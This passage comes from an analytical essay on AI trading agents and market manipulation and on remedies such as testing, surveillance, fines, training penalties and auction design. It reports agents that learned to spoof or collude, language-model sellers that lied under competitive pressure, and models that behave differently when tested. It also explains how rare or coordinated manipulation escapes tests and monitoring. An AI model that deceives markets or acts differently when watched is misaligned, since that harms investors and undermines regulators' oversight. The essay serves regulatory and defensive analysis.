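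His public warnings have since become more pointed. In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Agents could do all three without misleading anyone.

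In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, also concentrated on agents that respond alike to the same triggers. She thought the danger would be greater if agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. Such drift could include learning to manipulate, though she didn't mention manipulation. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, which it connects mainly to cyber and operational risks.

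Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee thinks agents still play a limited role in the most important financial functions. In an October survey of UK financial firms, 80 per cent of those that answered in full used agents to support human decisions, and 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, so they are limited evidence about trading.

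The Bank of England's tests also focus on herding, where traders react in the same way. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Breeden described this focus to Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026, after the committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank is building a simulated market with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank, as BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes. They will use it to compare language models that manage portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules, and to look for conditions that make their decisions more correlated. They could presumably also use it to test for deception, if they let some agents profit from misleading others.

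Seven Democratic members of the US House Financial Services Committee sent a letter with 13 questions to the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 23 June 2026. Finder reports that they asked what responsibilities brokers have when customers connect their own agents, and whether AI developers can be held accountable. They also raised market integrity and the risk that agents trained on similar data would make the same trades. The letter did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

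Simultaneous selling and deception may need different remedies. If agents used more varied models, fewer of them would sell at the same moment, but one agent could still mislead the rest. Even if every agent were honest, they could still all sell at once on true bad news.

### Testing agents before they trade

Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before they use it or change it substantially. Firms have to check that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. They must then introduce it cautiously, for example by limiting the number and value of its orders, and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

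Byrd's spoofing experiment was in effect such a test. Its simulated traders reacted to the agent, and it revealed the spoofing. But an agent that manipulates rarely is hard to catch. If it manipulates in one session out of 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that it won't do so at all in a test of 500 sessions. A firm would need to run about 3,000 sessions for a 95 per cent chance that the agent manipulates at least once, and would then have to recognise the manipulation.

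An agent that keeps learning can also change after it passes a test. Hall notes that continued training helps a model adapt but can overwrite what it learned before, which might include whatever made it pass. Breeden cites evidence that some language models behave differently in tests than in real use.

As a more cautious approach, Hall suggests that firms use deep learning to find trading signals and then put those signals into simpler, more predictable algorithms. He understood this to be common practice in 2024. A developer would probably notice a written rule that places a large bid and then sells, whereas the same strategy is hard to find in a neural network's weights. The firm gives up any extra profit the more complex model would have made. If that profit came from better forecasts, prices also become less accurate.

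### Surveillance across accounts and messages

In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026), chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said the regulator handles a billion rows of data a day. He said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets.

Checking each order faster will still miss some manipulation, because orders may be suspicious only in combination. An index fund might send exactly the same order as the agent that buys 2,500 shares just before the close to raise the payoff of 5,000 cash-settled contracts. The purchase looks suspicious only to someone who also knows about the contracts, the sale afterwards and the same trades a month earlier. If the contracts trade on a different exchange, neither exchange has all of this information.

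The conduct can also be spread over several agents. When Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas let two market-making programs learn together, the cautious one almost stopped spoofing and instead exploited its rival's false orders. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes how informed AI speculators could jointly manipulate momentum traders. Each speculator buys after good news and sells later, as many honest investors do, and they exchange no messages that would expose them.

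In other schemes, the messages are essential evidence. To catch Byrd's learning trader, an investigator would have to compare its social media posts with its trades. The check in Li and colleagues' virtual exchange did not cover messages.

Looking for coordinated groups of accounts produces many more false alarms than checking accounts individually. A market with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. If one innocent pair in 1,000 seems coordinated by chance, investigators will have about 500 false leads from pairs alone. Reading private messages would narrow the search but intrude on many honest people. Surveillance that only produces alerts does little harm to liquidity, but automatically blocking suspicious orders would also block some honest market makers, who cancel orders constantly. Detectors and manipulators also adapt to each other, so a detector's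 success on past cases probably overstates how well it will do in future.

### Stopping the market

Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards that would limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Hall wanted each trading algorithm to have its own loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation of a false news report, an automatic freeze on new orders worked far better than the pause that US exchanges use, and loss limits backfired if they made agents sell.

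These safeguards work better against identical reactions than against deception. They stop a large fall whatever caused it, but most spoofing never causes one. Michael Coscia's sequences of false orders each lasted about two-thirds of a second, and a spoofer who only wants a waiting order to fill sooner may not move the price.

A halt also delays price discovery when the news is true. If bad news cuts a share's value from 100 dollars to 90 and trading stops at 97, the last price remains seven dollars too high until trading resumes, and shareholders who need cash have to wait. Requiring a second source before agents act on news worked even better in the simulation, but it causes a similar delay because the first accurate report of an event often has no confirmation yet.

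### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a firm if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

p × F > G,

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine and G is the gain from manipulation. The agent that raises the closing price earns its owner $6,250 a month. If the authorities catch one such month in 50, the fine for each has to exceed 50 × 6,250 = $312,500. Making the firm hand back the $6,250 would cost it only $125 a month on average.

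*Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets*, by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, models this trade-off for a trader who has five minutes to sell 30 shares of Intel. The trader can sell immediately at the best bid, post an offer at the best ask and wait, or post that offer while also displaying large false bids to attract buyers. Each second of spoofing carries an expected fine, so the trader spoofs only when a false bid is worth more than the fine. The table shows averages over 10,000 simulations based on Nasdaq data from October 2017.

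| Expected fine per second of spoofing | Proceeds from the sale | Gain from spoofing, before the fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $3,011.82 | $12.13 |
| 2.7 cents | $3,006.76 | $7.07 |
| 4 cents | $2,999.69 | None, because the seller never spoofs |

The smaller fine reduces the seller's profit from spoofing but does not stop it. Everything in the model scales with order size, so for 9,000 shares the gain without a fine is about $3,640 and the fine that stops spoofing is $12 a second. Someone who spoofed for the full five minutes would face an expected fine of $3,600. If the authorities catch one such sale in 1,000, the actual fine has to be $3.6 million.

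That fine is probably too high, because the model exaggerates the gain. Only about 27 cents of the $12.13 comes from trading on better terms, by waiting more often instead of selling immediately. The rest comes from a price that keeps rising because other traders treat the false bids as real for the whole five minutes. Cartea and colleagues describe the case with no fine as extreme. If traders became suspicious, the gain would shrink and a smaller fine would be enough.

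A more basic difficulty is that the seller in this model knows about the fine, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent responds only to its reward, which doesn't include a fine imposed years later. The fine has to work through the owner, who can change the reward or retire the agent. An owner who doesn't know that the agent manipulates can't weigh the gain from manipulation against the fine, although the prospect of a large fine is a reason to find out. Whether the owner has to pay at all depends on the liability rules.

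Large fines also make a regulator's mistakes expensive for honest traders. If a regulator fined a market maker $312,500 for one honest order in a million, the average cost would be 31 cents an order. A market maker that earns 20 cents an order would have to widen its spread or leave the market. The fine can therefore be very large only if the evidence behind it is very reliable.

### Training agents not to manipulate

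A developer can put the penalty into the agent's training instead of waiting for a fine. After Byrd's agent had learned to spoof, he trained a second program to recognise sequences of actions that resembled those of his handwritten spoofer. He then used the second program's output to adjust the agent's rewards and choice of actions. The agent avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it would have by spoofing.

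This is encouraging because nobody had to write down an exact definition of spoofing. But the recogniser was trained on one spoofer in one simulated market, and it might not detect a strategy that works differently. Restraint reduces profit, so firms will be much more willing to train their agents this way if the rules bind everyone.

Another possibility is to increase the penalty for holding shares, which can stop Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas's market maker from spoofing to get rid of a holding. However, a higher penalty also makes the market maker less likely to buy from people who want to sell, so the market would become less liquid.

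Breeden raised the broader idea of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. The wrong goal could do a lot of harm. Suppose a regulator made every agent subtract $2,000 from its reward for each dollar by which its orders moved the price. In the running example, where 1,000 shares move the price by a dollar, this would stop the trader who makes $500 by buying 1,000 shares and selling them to followers. But it would also discourage informed trading, which makes prices more accurate. If market makers kept the same pricing rule, the insider who knows that a share trading at $100 is worth $110 would buy 4,000 shares instead of 5,000, and the price would reach $104 on average instead of $105.

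### Reputation penalties for marketplace agents

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for use in an online shop whose operator cannot check what sellers claim. Language models wrote the product listings and were instructed to be honest. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were still false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure.

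The operator sees only complaints, and some satisfied customers complain by mistake. After each round, it lowers a seller's reputation by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (D − 0.075),

or by nothing if this is negative. Here D is the share of customers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. An honest seller with 5 per cent mistaken complaints loses nothing. If 17.5 per cent of customers complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c, but one with a reputation of zero would lose only 0.10c. The rule is harsher on trusted sellers because customers examine their claims less carefully, so each lie produces fewer complaints.

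Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96 per cent under three established reputation rules and 91 per cent under a flat penalty for every complaint. They kept 89 per cent when the new rule made no allowance for mistaken complaints. With the allowance, the new rule also had the best overall result for all four models tested, counting both misled customers and honest sellers' lost sales.

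The penalty protected customers partly by reducing the sales of sellers with bad ratings, but it barely changed how often the models lied. Lying fell sharply only when Yang and colleagues also gave a penalised seller a short note with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have hurt them. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the rate of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

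Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and appears only after a loss of reputation. This is doubtful because, when they showed the note in every round, the models became honest even where lying carried no penalty. The models may have read the note as a hint to behave well. In practice, the seller's owner would have to install the note, and an owner who profits from false claims has little reason to do so.

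When told to lie as much as they could without triggering the penalty, models misjudged the limit, lost their reputations and still misled 24 to 35 per cent of customers. A perfectly calculating seller would have misled only 2.3 per cent, because staying below the limit allows very few lies.

A similar rule might restrain agents that publish stock tips, but the complaints would be much less reliable. The honest forecaster in the earlier example is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and many disappointed followers would complain. When Yang and colleagues raised the rate of mistaken complaints to 20 per cent, the calculating seller could mislead 12.5 per cent of customers. The rule would be of little use against spoofing on an anonymous exchange, where traders can't tell whose order they are looking at.

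### Hiding part of the order book

An exchange can make false orders less useful by hiding part of the order book from traders. Wang and colleagues simulated a spoofer that placed a false bid just below the best one, and tested a market that hides the price levels nearest the middle of the book.

The order book starts with four bids, at 101.01, 101.00, 100.99 and 100.98. If the exchange hides the best two levels on each side, nobody sees a false bid for 200 shares at 101.00. The spoofer would have to move it to 100.99 or lower for traders to see it. A false bid there makes only bids at or below that price look likely to fail, so it does less to persuade traders to bid higher.

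Hiding levels of the order book also takes information away from honest traders. The imbalance that helped Gould and Bonart predict the next price change comes entirely from the best bid and the best ask, which this design hides first. Wang and colleagues found that hiding levels weakened spoofing but made the book less useful to the traders who learned from it. In some of the markets they studied, hiding a moderate number of levels still left traders better off overall. There is also some evidence from a real market. False orders on the Korea Exchange became much rarer after it changed what it disclosed about the order book.

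The best amount of the order book to hide depends on how common spoofing is. In a market with almost no spoofing, hiding the book mostly makes prices less accurate.

### Periodic auctions

Most exchanges match orders continuously. In a periodic auction, the exchange collects orders for a set time, perhaps a second, and then matches them at a single price. If it keeps the orders secret until then, a false order can't mislead other traders because they can't see it. Coscia would often have placed and cancelled his false orders between two auctions without anyone seeing them. The secrecy is essential, because traders can still spoof if the exchange displays orders and allows cancellations until the last moment.

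Auctions are much less effective against manipulation through real trades. Each round of trading in Kyle's model is already a sealed auction, with one price for everyone's combined orders. The trader who buys 1,000 shares and then sells to followers who bought 1,500 still makes $500.

Longer auctions can reduce the gain from raising a benchmark, because more random orders arrive in each auction. Combining four rounds of Kyle's market into a single auction would double the standard deviation of the random orders from 5,000 to 10,000 shares, which would halve the price impact of each share. A trader holding 5,000 cash-settled contracts could then make at most $3,125 by buying shares, down from $6,250.

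This also slows price discovery. In a single auction, an insider's orders move the price only halfway to the share's value on average, while several auctions in a row would bring it closer. People who want to trade immediately have to wait, and they briefly don't know what price they will get. That could reduce liquidity, but liquidity could also improve, because market makers would no longer lose money to rivals who react a few microseconds faster and so could offer better prices.
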